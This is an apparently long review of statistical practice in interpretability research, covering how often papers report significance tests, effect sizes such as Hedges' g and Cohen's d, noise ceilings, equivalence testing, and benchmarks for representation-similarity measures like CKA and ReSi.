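*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) comes closest to a direct count of how often studies report significance tests, but none of its 32 variables records a significance test or a confidence interval. This systematic review covers 337 papers, up to July 2025, on whether language models represent syntax. Its variables include the models, the languages tested, the interpretability method and whether each study found evidence of syntactic knowledge.

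This makes the review's totals harder to interpret. Probing usually means training a classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from hidden states. Of 147 studies that used it, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Of 140 papers on internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear supporting evidence. Both figures are based on the papers' own conclusions, and the experiments with randomised copies of BERT showed that a classifier can do better than guessing even on an untrained network. The database is public, so other researchers could add a column for statistical reporting without searching for the papers again.

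Two 2026 audits of interpretability papers examined causal claims, not how often papers report significance tests. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared causal wording with the evidence for it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counted papers that tested their explanations on people.

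### Counts from 2017 to 2020

Three groups of researchers examined papers from 2017, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. In *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) searched the text of 194 papers from ICLR, a deep learning conference. Eleven papers contained a term related to hypothesis testing, such as "p-value", "t-test" or "Wilcoxon", and eleven contained "confidence interval". Some papers may have contained both, so between 11 and 22 papers (6% to 11%) used at least one of these terms.

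A keyword search is crude. It counts papers that mention a p-value without computing one, and this search would have missed a permutation test or a bootstrap described in other words. But Bajgar and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller group of papers that reported results on a popular reading-comprehension dataset. None of these papers, more than ten in all, gave a significance test or a confidence interval.

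Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, read papers instead of searching them for keywords. From 679 abstracts from the 2017 NIPS conference, now called NeurIPS, they selected 121 papers that proposed a new method for supervised learning. Two reviewers judged each paper, and a third resolved disagreements. About 32% of the papers gave confidence intervals for performance, but none of these explained the calculation or cited a source for it. Only 3%, or about four papers, formally compared the new method with another, for example with a hypothesis test.

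Király and colleagues also found that 91% of the papers gave no result for an uninformed baseline, such as guessing. The equivalent omission for a similarity score is the null baseline, and leaving it out can matter more than leaving out the significance test.

Significance tests were more common in language research. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, found that 63 of 180 experimental long papers at the ACL conference (35%) and 18 of 33 experimental articles in the journal TACL (55%) reported significance. They presume that the journal's reviewing is stricter. The difference between 3% at NIPS and 35% at ACL in the same year probably reflects the habits of the two fields, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for interpretability research, which draws on both fields.

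Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers on GLUE, a set of language tasks. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test data. Card and colleagues estimated that about 51% of the reported improvements would have been significant. The estimate is rough, because they had to predict, rather than count, how often two models would agree on an answer. If it is about right, chance could explain many of the reported improvements.

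They also examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at the 2019 EMNLP conference. About 34% of the experiments did not state the number of ratings per item, and 28% did not state the number of raters. Without these numbers, readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

### Counts from 2024 and 2025

More recently, one researcher checked 64 papers from SIGIR 2025, a conference on information retrieval. All but one compared some measure several times. Of those 63, 25 (40%) reported a significance test, and two of the 25 (8%) corrected for multiple tests. The count was informal, and the researcher did not say how the papers were chosen. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval would be 29% to 52% for the share that reported a test and 2% to 25% for the share of those that corrected.

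In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by language models. Just under 10% reported a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human judgments. None used a power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed to detect a given effect.

Mei and colleagues did not count significance tests, so some of the other 90% of papers may have reported a p-value. They also coded only the first human evaluation in each paper. On the other hand, they gave credit for a standard deviation, which does not show how precise the mean rating is.

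They also had a language model code all 1,891 papers from 2023 to 2025, and found that reporting changed little over those years. The model agreed with the human coders on this item for 94% of a validation set. That is weaker support than it seems, because answering "no" for every paper would have been right about 90% of the time.

### No test, a wrong test and an uncorrected test

The study by Dror and colleagues is the only one of these surveys that separates papers with no significance test from papers with an unsuitable one, two problems that a single percentage would combine.

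| Experimental papers from 2017 | ACL | TACL |
|---|---|---|
| No significance test | 117 | 15 |
| Test reported but not named | 21 | 3 |
| Named test, judged wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Named test, not judged wrong | 36 | 15 |
| Total | 180 | 33 |

Only a fifth of the ACL papers both named their significance test and avoided one that Dror and colleagues judged wrong. The researchers also noticed that many authors used "significant" to mean large or important, so the word alone is not evidence that they ran a test.

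They counted a test as wrong if it was a t-test on a measure that is not an average, a t-test on classification results, or a bootstrap on a small test set. They did not count a test as wrong for treating related observations as independent, although they warn that observations in language data are rarely independent. Sentences in a standard dataset often come from the same newspaper article or parliamentary debate. The true number of unsuitable tests is therefore probably higher than six. In similarity studies, pairs that share items or models are not independent either.

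An unsuitable significance test can do more harm than no test, because a tiny p-value makes the question look settled, whereas readers of a paper with no test at least know that it is open.

An uncorrected test may be valid on its own, but it overstates the evidence when it is one of many. At ACL, 110 papers used several datasets, and three of them corrected for multiple tests. Those 110 include papers that reported no test, so this share can't be compared with the 8% at SIGIR. Only 63 ACL papers reported a test, so the share that made a correction, among papers with both a test and several datasets, is at least about 5%. In TACL, four of the 19 papers that needed a correction made one.

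Readers can often correct for multiple tests themselves if a paper gives exact p-values and the number of tests. The researcher who checked the SIGIR papers tried this on a small sample from CHIIR, a related conference, where some papers reported p-values as below 0.05, 0.01 or 0.001. Only about 45% of the results would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

### The NeurIPS checklist

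NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist to every paper and rejects papers without one. The seventh question is whether the paper reports properly defined error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes the final checklist with the paper.

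Under the guidelines, a paper can answer "yes" without running a significance test, because error bars or confidence intervals also count, and only the experiments that support its main claims need them. Authors should also state which source of variation the error bars measure (such as different starting values or different splits of the data), how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection if the authors justify it, and the instructions give the example of error bars that would take too much computing power.

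Recent answers vary a good deal. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers "yes", refers to standard errors and significance where relevant, and includes confidence intervals in every figure that shows means. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automated interpretability scores, also answers "yes" but mentions confidence intervals for only one set of results.

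For comparison, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes its statistics in a dedicated section. It gives 95% intervals for proportions, computes intervals for several other scores from 1,000 bootstrap resamples, and compares interventions with McNemar's test, which suits paired yes-or-no outcomes. All these calculations use results a study already has.

Balasubramanian and Feizi answered "no" in *Retrieval is Enough* (July 2026), explaining that all their error bars were much smaller than the effects and that all the effects were statistically significant. The paper presents HARP, a system in which a language model interprets a hidden state by looking up similar ones in a database. Their reason is plausible for some results. For instance, in tests on 200 passages from each of two datasets, HARP's descriptions covered 1.9 and 1.6 times as many of a text's main concepts as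 those of two rival methods.

It is less convincing for another of the main results, an advantage of 0.10 in AUC over one of the rivals. AUC is the probability that a text containing a concept scores higher than a text without it. The advantage was for difficult negatives, which are texts on the same topic that avoid the concept itself. Each of the ten concepts had 36 positive texts but only two to eight difficult negatives, or about 48 difficult negatives in total.

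If both methods had an AUC of around 0.8 over the pooled texts, a standard formula would give each a standard error of about 0.03. If their errors were unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 0.10 ± 0.08. It would be narrower if both methods tended to fail on the same texts. The advantage is probably real, but the error bar is not much smaller than the effect. Printing the error bars would have let readers check this and see which source of variation the bars measured.

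NeurIPS publishes the checklists, so tallying the answers in interpretability papers would quickly give a first direct count. That count would cover only what authors report about their own work. Mei and colleagues point out that nobody outside the author team validates such checklists and that reviewers rarely audit them.

### Reasons for leaving out tests

The NeurIPS instructions give cost as the reason for not reporting statistical significance. Bajgar and colleagues also note that repeating experiments is expensive, that researchers may prefer to spend the money on improving their model, and that reviewers did not seem to demand sound statistics. Cost is a good reason not to train a large model 20 times, but it doesn't justify leaving out an interval over inputs or a permutation test, because both reuse hidden states that the researchers have already computed.

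A significance test can still be useful with a very large sample, even though it may seem pointless because almost any difference is significant with enough data. If many of the pairs share the same items, the sample is effectively smaller than the number of pairs suggests.

Whether a sample is large enough also depends on the size of the difference. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement in accuracy that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting on each GLUE task. For the largest task, with 390,965 test items, this was 0.11 percentage points, well below the average claimed improvement of 0.36. For a sentiment task with 1,821 items, it was 1.02 points, while the average claimed improvement was 0.57, so a sample that a researcher might well consider large was too small for the typical claim. When a sample is large enough, a narrow confidence interval shows this better than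 a p-value does.

A deterministic model gives the same hidden state every time it runs on the same input, so a claim about one network and one fixed set of inputs has no chance variation to test. But claims more often extend to other sentences or other training runs, where results can vary by chance.

*Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies models' answers rather than their hidden states, answers "no" on the checklist because of its **descriptive aims**. It reports counts from a small diagnostic study and does not claim that its method is significantly better, so the answer is consistent with its claims. A descriptive study of similarity still needs a baseline, however, and the shuffled scores that provide one also give a p-value with almost no extra work.

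Some researchers may also leave out significance tests because they **object to significance testing itself**. Dror and colleagues cite several papers that propose abandoning it, partly because language data rarely meet the assumption of independence. Király and colleagues accept that researchers often misinterpret tests and that journals misuse them to decide what to publish. They reply that these are criticisms of misuse, and that a claim of improvement still needs a formal measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. But an interval will usually be too narrow if researchers treat related observations as independent.

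## Reading small differences in similarity

A significance test can show that a difference of 0.02 between two similarity scores is reliably above zero, but not that it is large. The difference may be trivial or may exceed the whole range between the scores of unrelated and identical hidden states, depending on the spread of the scores, the null baseline and the measurement noise.

### Effect sizes based on spread

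Cohen's d divides the difference between two group means by the standard deviation within the groups:

$$d=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{s_p},\qquad s_p=\sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

Here n is the number of scores in each group, x̄ is their mean and s is their standard deviation. A d of 0.5 means the two groups' means are half a standard deviation apart.

In small samples, d is slightly too large on average. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends reporting Hedges' g, which corrects for this:

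$$g=d\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)$$

The correction lowers the value by 10% with five items per group and by less than 0.1% with 500.

The probability of superiority is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. It is 0.5 if the groups do not differ and 1 if they do not overlap. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the difference between two random members has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, measured in standard deviations of the scores. The probability is therefore

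$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Similarity scores close to 1 are often skewed, so it is safer to count. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed data, describes the count, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other and takes the share of pairs in which the first scores higher. If ties count as half, the result is the AUC, the measure that Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, use to judge classifiers.

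### The same gap in two settings

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, tested whether language models can reconstruct missing events from an archive of Black history. To find documents that the models had not seen in training, they searched OLMo-2's public training data for every sentence in the archive. They counted a document as seen if it had at least 100 matches.

To check these labels, they took 500 seen and 500 unseen documents, gave OLMo-2 the first 20 sentences of each, and had it write the next 25 sentences in five passages. They then computed the cosine between each generated passage and the real one, using TF-IDF vectors rather than hidden states. A TF-IDF vector has one entry per word, which is larger if the word is frequent in the passage and smaller if it occurs in both passages. The cosine therefore measures shared vocabulary and cannot be negative.

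The mean cosine was 0.3009 for seen documents and 0.2782 for unseen ones. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0115 to 0.0341, and the one-sided tests gave p < 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons. The average difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference is also small compared with the variation between documents. Hedges' g was 0.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the probability of superiority was 0.575. If the scores are roughly normal, the two distributions overlap by 90%, and someone guessing from the score alone whether a document was seen would be right about 55% of the time. Sui and colleagues call the effect modest and, reasonably, use it only to support the labels as a whole.

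The size of the difference in cosine between seen and unseen documents does not show that memorisation caused it. The seen documents averaged about 6,700 tokens and the unseen ones about 1,900, perhaps because a long document has more chances to reach 100 matches. The groups may also differ in genre or style, which could change the cosine even if the model had memorised nothing.

For contrast, suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model in two ways and compares each version's hidden states with those of the original. The mean cosine is 0.99 after the first method and 0.97 after the second, with a standard deviation across sentences of 0.005 in each group. The raw difference is slightly smaller than in *Critical Confabulation*, but d is 0.02/0.005, or 4.

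| | *Critical Confabulation* | Constructed case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosines | 0.301 and 0.278 | 0.99 and 0.97 |
| Raw difference | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.25 | 4 |
| Probability of superiority | 0.575 | 0.998 |
| Overlap of the distributions | 90% | 5% |
| Difference in angle | 1.4° | 6.0° |

The last row does not depend on the spread. Near a cosine of 1, a small fall in cosine corresponds to a large change in angle. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 increases the angle from 8.1 to 14.1 degrees, whereas the two means in *Critical Confabulation* correspond to 72.5 and 73.9 degrees.

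### Share of the available range

A difference also means more if the scores have little room to vary. If b is the null baseline and the maximum is 1, the share of the range that a difference covers is

$$\frac{s_1-s_2}{1-b}$$

which is also the difference between the two scores after rescaling them by the baseline. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) measured the average cosine between the hidden states of different prompts. It was around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. A difference of 0.02 therefore covers 2.5% of the range in the first two and 10% in the third. In layer 11 of XLNet, random tokens had a mean cosine of 0.981, so the entire range is only 0.019.

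Sui and colleagues give no baseline for their TF-IDF comparison, such as the cosine between a generated passage and a real passage from another document. Common words alone would put that baseline above zero. If the baseline were 0.20, the scores would exceed it by 0.101 for seen documents and 0.078 for unseen ones, so the excess would be 29% larger for seen documents. If the baseline were zero, the excess would be only 8% larger.

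Dividing by 1 - b magnifies random error as much as it magnifies a real difference, so the result still needs a confidence interval.

### The noise ceiling

Measurement noise can keep even a perfect match well below 1. For correlations, the noise ceiling follows from the reliability of each measurement, which is the share of its variance that would recur in a repeat measurement. If R_X and R_Y are the two reliabilities and the errors are independent, then

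$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

and the ceiling is √(R_X R_Y). Suppose that a brain recording yields a similarity matrix with a reliability of 0.25, and a network's matrix has no noise. The ceiling is then 0.5. A rise in the RSA correlation from 0.44 to 0.46 closes a third of the remaining gap, from 0.06 to 0.04. With a ceiling of 1, the same rise would close less than 4% of it.

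Neuroscientists usually estimate the ceiling from the agreement between people. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* compares network layers with brain scans of people listening to sounds. It correlates each participant's matrix with the average matrix of the others. The mean of these correlations is a lower bound, because the average of the others still contains some noise. Including the participant in the average gives an upper bound, because the participant's own noise then appears on both sides. When Nili and colleagues simulated 12 subjects, the model that had generated the data scored between the two bounds, as it should. The toolbox by Schütt and colleagues marks models that score significantly below the lower bound, which leave some of the explainable variation in the data unexplained.

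A trained network is nearly deterministic, so the highest possible cosine between two of its hidden states is essentially 1. Noise enters when researchers estimate a quantity from a sample of inputs. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) studied the refusal direction, which is the mean hidden state for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless ones. Researchers compare this direction before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits.

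Let δ be the true distance between the two means, σ the standard deviation of each neuron within a class, d the number of neurons and n the number of prompts per class. If a researcher splits the prompts in half and estimates the direction from each half, the noise in each estimate has an average squared length of 4dσ²/n. The expected cosine between the two estimates is

$$E[\cos]\approx\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+4d\sigma^2/n}=\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{n\delta^2}{d\sigma^2}$$

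This formula has the same form as the one for hidden states that share a mean direction, with the true refusal direction in place of the mean. In six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class, it gave values of 0.978 to 0.994 and matched direct measurements to within 0.0008. Varshney calls this level a noise floor, but it works as a ceiling because two independent estimates of an unchanged direction would, on average, agree no better than this.

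Varshney computed the refusal direction from 89 prompts per class at full precision and again after quantizing the weights to 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from random halves of the prompts had a mean cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 across 200 splits. The cosine between the full-precision and 4-bit directions was 0.9647. That is 0.0156, or three standard deviations, below the split-half mean, so Varshney concludes that quantization rotated the direction.

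This comparison understates the evidence. Each half contained only 44 or 45 prompts, and by the same formula two independent estimates from 89 prompts per class would have a cosine of about 0.990. The full-precision and 4-bit estimates also used the same prompts, so they shared some of their noise, which should have raised their cosine further. Shared noise explains how the cosine for 8-bit weights could be 0.9999, well above the split-half level.

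A high score can also be hard to interpret without the number of prompts. An earlier study reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a full-precision and a quantized Llama-2-7B but did not say how many prompts it used. Varshney estimates that directions computed from split halves of the data would have a cosine of 0.958 to 0.984 with 100 prompts per class, and 0.996 to 0.998 with 1,024.

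### Sample size and variance explained

A p-value combines the size of an effect with the size of the sample, so a tiny effect becomes significant once the sample is large enough. For a correlation r over n independent observations, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

which grows roughly with the square root of n. The share of variance explained is r². For a correlation of 0.05, it is 0.25% at any sample size.

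| Independent observations | p-value for r = 0.05 | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | -0.15 to 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.26 | -0.04 to 0.14 |
| 1,540 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000006 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

With 10,000 observations, the p-value is overwhelming evidence that the correlation is above zero, but the interval shows just as clearly that the correlation is no larger than about 0.07. Interpretability researchers can easily collect 10,000 hidden states, so they will often find small but statistically significant correlations. The table also assumes independent observations, but tokens from the same response are not independent.

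### How averaging raises correlations

The same relation can produce a much weaker correlation across single tokens than across whole texts. Suppose a researcher has 50 texts of 100 tokens each, with a difficulty rating for each text and a similarity score for each token. Across the 5,000 tokens, the correlation between difficulty and similarity is 0.05. If the researcher averages the similarity scores within each text, the correlation between the 50 averages and difficulty can be 0.45.

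Averaging leaves the effect of difficulty intact, because all tokens in a text share one rating, but it cancels much of the noise. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging over k tokens changes the correlation to

$$r_k=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/k}}$$

For k = 100, the correlation is 0.45, and the variance explained rises from 0.25% to 20%. A one-point increase in difficulty is still associated with the same change in similarity, and the evidence is about equally strong, with t about 3.5 in both analyses.

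Real tokens from the same text share some noise, which averaging over the text cannot remove. If 5% of the noise variance is shared in this way, the correlation between the averages is only 0.20. The result is then significant if the tokens are treated as independent (p = 0.0004), but not if the 50 averages are used (p = 0.16). The second p-value is the reliable one because tokens that share noise are not independent.

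Correlations are comparable only at the same level of aggregation. A study that averages over longer texts, more prompts or more layers will tend to report a larger correlation, even if the underlying relation is no stronger. Averaging also tends to increase Cohen's d. Sui and colleagues compared averages over the five passages of each document, and single passages would have varied more and given a smaller g.

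### Effect sizes in a neurofeedback experiment

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested whether language models can control their own hidden states. The experiment is modelled on neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score. The score came from a classifier that used the model's hidden state to estimate, for example, how positive the sentence was. In one condition, positive hidden states earned high scores, and in another, negative ones did.

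The classifier's output after 50 turns was the main outcome, along with the model's own judgment of whether the sentence was positive. Across four models, three datasets, five layers and both outcomes, 45 of 120 comparisons were significant in the expected direction after correction for multiple tests. Aoki and colleagues also computed Cohen's d for the classifier's output, with a standard error of

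$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}+\frac{d^2}{4n}}$$

where n is the number of sentences per condition. The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 standard errors, or about d ± 0.17 with 256 sentences. Every d was below 0.5. When they repeated the experiment and told the models that the score came from their internal activations, 38 comparisons were significant and the largest d was 0.25, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.42.

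Reporting d with an interval is much more informative than a count of significant results. But both conditions used the same sentences, and the formula for the standard error treats them as separate groups. For paired data, a second effect size divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences. If the two conditions have equal spread and a correlation of r across sentences, then

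$$d_z=\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

Suppose that d is 0.10 and that r is 0.9 because some sentences score higher than others in both conditions. The interval for d would run from -0.07 to 0.27, but d_z would be 0.22 and a one-sided paired test would give p = 0.0002. The shift would be small compared with the differences between sentences but fairly consistent across sentences. Lakens gives an example in which the same means and standard deviations yield an explained variance of 26% or 71%, depending on whether the measurements are paired. A paper therefore needs to state which version of the effect size it reports.

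### Why Cohen's labels do not transfer

Aoki and colleagues describe their effects as small because d is below 0.5. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and recommends them only for findings too new to compare with anything else. Even in psychology, an intervention that reduced suicide with a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal.

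The labels fit hidden states even less well, because d divides the shift by a spread that depends largely on the researcher's choice of prompts. Prompts built from one template vary little, so a tiny shift can give a huge d. An example is the standardised effect size of 4.4 in the bilingual study by Benymon and colleagues. Varied prompts from the web would give a smaller d for the same shift.

The labels can also make a substantial change sound trivial. For the models' own judgments, Aoki and colleagues used Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

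$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}$$

The largest h in the repeat experiment was 0.49, just under the threshold. An h of that size could mean that the share of sentences a model judged positive rose from 50% to 73%, which few readers would call small. The inconsistency of the results is better evidence against reliable control, since only 8 of 40 comparisons were significant on the dataset of true and false statements, compared with 24 of 40 on the sentiment dataset.

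It is more useful to compare a small difference with other differences in the same model and on the same scale. If two training runs of one recipe typically differ by 0.03, a difference of 0.02 between recipes is unremarkable, even if its effect size (d) is large.

### Equivalence tests

Researchers who claim that two representations are the same often rely on the lack of a statistically significant difference between them. This is weak evidence because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to test such a claim directly.

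No finite sample can show that a difference is exactly zero. An equivalence test instead asks whether the difference is smaller than a margin δ, which the researcher fixes in advance. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), computes

$$t_L=\frac{(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)+\delta}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad t_U=\frac{(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)-\delta}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

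A large positive t_L rules out a true difference of -δ or lower, and a large negative t_U rules out one of δ or higher. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can call the scores equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between -δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

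A comparison can be tested separately for significance and for equivalence, so it has four possible outcomes. With an equivalence margin of 0.02, three of them occur in the bilingual study, and the last row of the table is a constructed example of the fourth.

| Difference in mean cosine | 95% interval | Differs from zero | Equivalent within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish minus German, first transformer layer | 0.015 to 0.048 | Yes | No |
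| Finnish minus German, second transformer layer | -0.024 to 0.0025 | No | No |
| With and without a penalty on changing important parameters | Within 0.002 of zero (13 of 16 comparisons) | Yes | Yes |
| Constructed example | -0.006 to 0.010 | No | Yes |

The data for the second transformer layer are inconclusive because the 90% interval would extend down to about -0.022, just outside the margin. With a margin of 0.03, the same data would show equivalence.

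Narrow margins need large samples. For two independent groups with no true difference, the number of items needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_{\beta/2})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the margin in standard deviations, α is the significance level and 1 - β is the chance of showing equivalence. The z values are the matching cut-offs of the normal distribution, 1.64 and 1.28 for a 5% level and an 80% chance. A margin of half a standard deviation then needs about 70 items per group, and a margin of a tenth needs about 1,700. With paired data, the number of pairs needed is half the number per group, if the margin is in standard deviations of the differences.

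For claims about a training method, the sample size is the number of runs. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed an experiment in which two training methods had AUCs within 0.006 of each other. With two runs per method and a margin of 0.01, the equivalence test gave p = 0.33. In their simulations, this design had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and reaching an 80% chance would take 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical. Testing each run on more images would not have solved this, because it doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

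To claim that a similarity score has reached its ceiling, a researcher needs only one of the two tests, because the true score cannot exceed the ceiling. The test passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is above the ceiling minus the margin. Without such a test, Varshney recommends writing "no detected movement" instead of "preservation", and uses that wording for the 8-bit cosine of 0.9999. In that comparison, the rule for detecting a rotation could not have detected a drop of less than about 0.01.

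Some recent studies of representations use equivalence tests. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), which is about removing a class of images from a trained network, uses a margin of five percentage points and notes that researchers in its field usually judge similarity by inspection. It had 10 classes but estimated that it needed about 40 for its noisiest measure. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of classifier across ten models, with a margin of 0.03 on a correlation, which is twice the tolerance it had observed for differences among the top three layers.

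The margin is the weakest part of many equivalence tests. Lakens suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical reason for a margin use the smallest effect that their sample could reliably detect. With 100 items per group, that is about 0.4 standard deviations. This makes the test feasible, but it lets smaller studies count larger differences as "the same". For hidden states, a better margin would be the smallest change in similarity that affects the model's behaviour.

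## Whether a change in the score reflects a change in behaviour

Researchers can base an equivalence margin on behaviour only if the similarity score changes when behaviour does, and often it doesn't. Networks with nearly identical scores can respond differently to unusual inputs. Conversely, Armenta rescaled the neurons of image classifiers and lowered their CKA without changing their outputs. Several groups have therefore altered networks in known ways and checked whether score and behaviour change together.

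### Correlating scores with accuracy

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, introduced this kind of test. It has four steps:

1. Collect sets of hidden states that differ in a known way, such as the layer, the training seed or the number of deleted directions.
2. Measure accuracy on some task for each set, and take the most accurate set as the reference.
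3. For every set, compute its dissimilarity from the reference and its difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two.

The study compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity.

In one experiment, Ding and colleagues took the last layer of BERT-base, which has 768 neurons, and deleted its principal directions, starting with those of least variance. They measured how well a simple classifier could still predict the sentiment of film reviews. They called a change detectable once the dissimilarity exceeded that between two copies of BERT trained from different seeds. CKA did not reach this level until they had deleted 97% of the directions, which leaves about 23, although they give the number as ten in their introduction. By then,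 accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance reached the level after they had deleted 85% of the directions, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA reached it after 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

CKA is slow to change because it depends on squared variances. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the CKA between a layer and its truncated copy is

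$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}$$

The corresponding Procrustes similarity has the same form as CKA, but with the variance along each direction, λ_i, in place of λ_i². Suppose one direction has a variance of 10 and a hundred others have 0.1 each. Deleting the hundred removes half of the total variance, but lowers CKA only to 0.995, compared with 0.71 for the Procrustes similarity.

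The table gives the Spearman correlations between dissimilarity and difference in accuracy. Where the researchers tested several layers separately, it shows the average.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment, new classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and pretraining seed | Sentiment, new classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
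| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed, image classifiers | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The high correlations in the top two rows are the easiest to achieve. Moving to another layer or deleting hundreds of directions changes almost everything about the hidden states, so most measures would follow the trend. The accuracy in these rows also comes from a new classifier trained on the hidden states, which can use them differently from the network itself.

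The HANS result is more impressive because the scores detected differences in behaviour that appear only on unusual inputs, even though the hidden states came only from ordinary sentences. The test used 100 copies of BERT that performed about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but whose accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. CKA's correlation fell from 0.66 in layer 7 to 0.19 in layer 12, while PWCCA's fell from 0.65 to 0.57.

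Ding and colleagues offer the last three rows as a challenge set for future measures. For numerical reasoning, only 4 of the 24 combinations of measure and layer had p-values below 0.05. For antonyms, 18 of 24 did, but these p-values were calculated as if the 100 models were independent, when they came from ten pretraining runs. If most of the variation came from pretraining, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so chance could explain the antonym results too.

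### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended the approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Their benchmark has six tests:

- **Accuracy difference:** do models trained from different seeds have less similar hidden states if their accuracy differs more?
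- **Output difference:** the same, using how much the models' individual predictions differ.
- **Random labels:** are models more similar if the same share of their training labels was random?
- **Shortcuts:** are models more similar if they learned to rely equally on an artificial clue to the answer?
- **Augmentation:** are models more similar if their training data included equally strong distortions?
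- **Layer order:** are nearby layers of a model more similar than distant ones?

The table shows the results for BERT on film-review sentiment. "Neighbours" is Jaccard similarity, a form of neighbour overlap.

| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Neighbours | PWCCA | Best of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | -0.06 | -0.23 | -0.14 | 0.17 | -0.33 | 0.35 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.54 | -0.32 | 0.56 |
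| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
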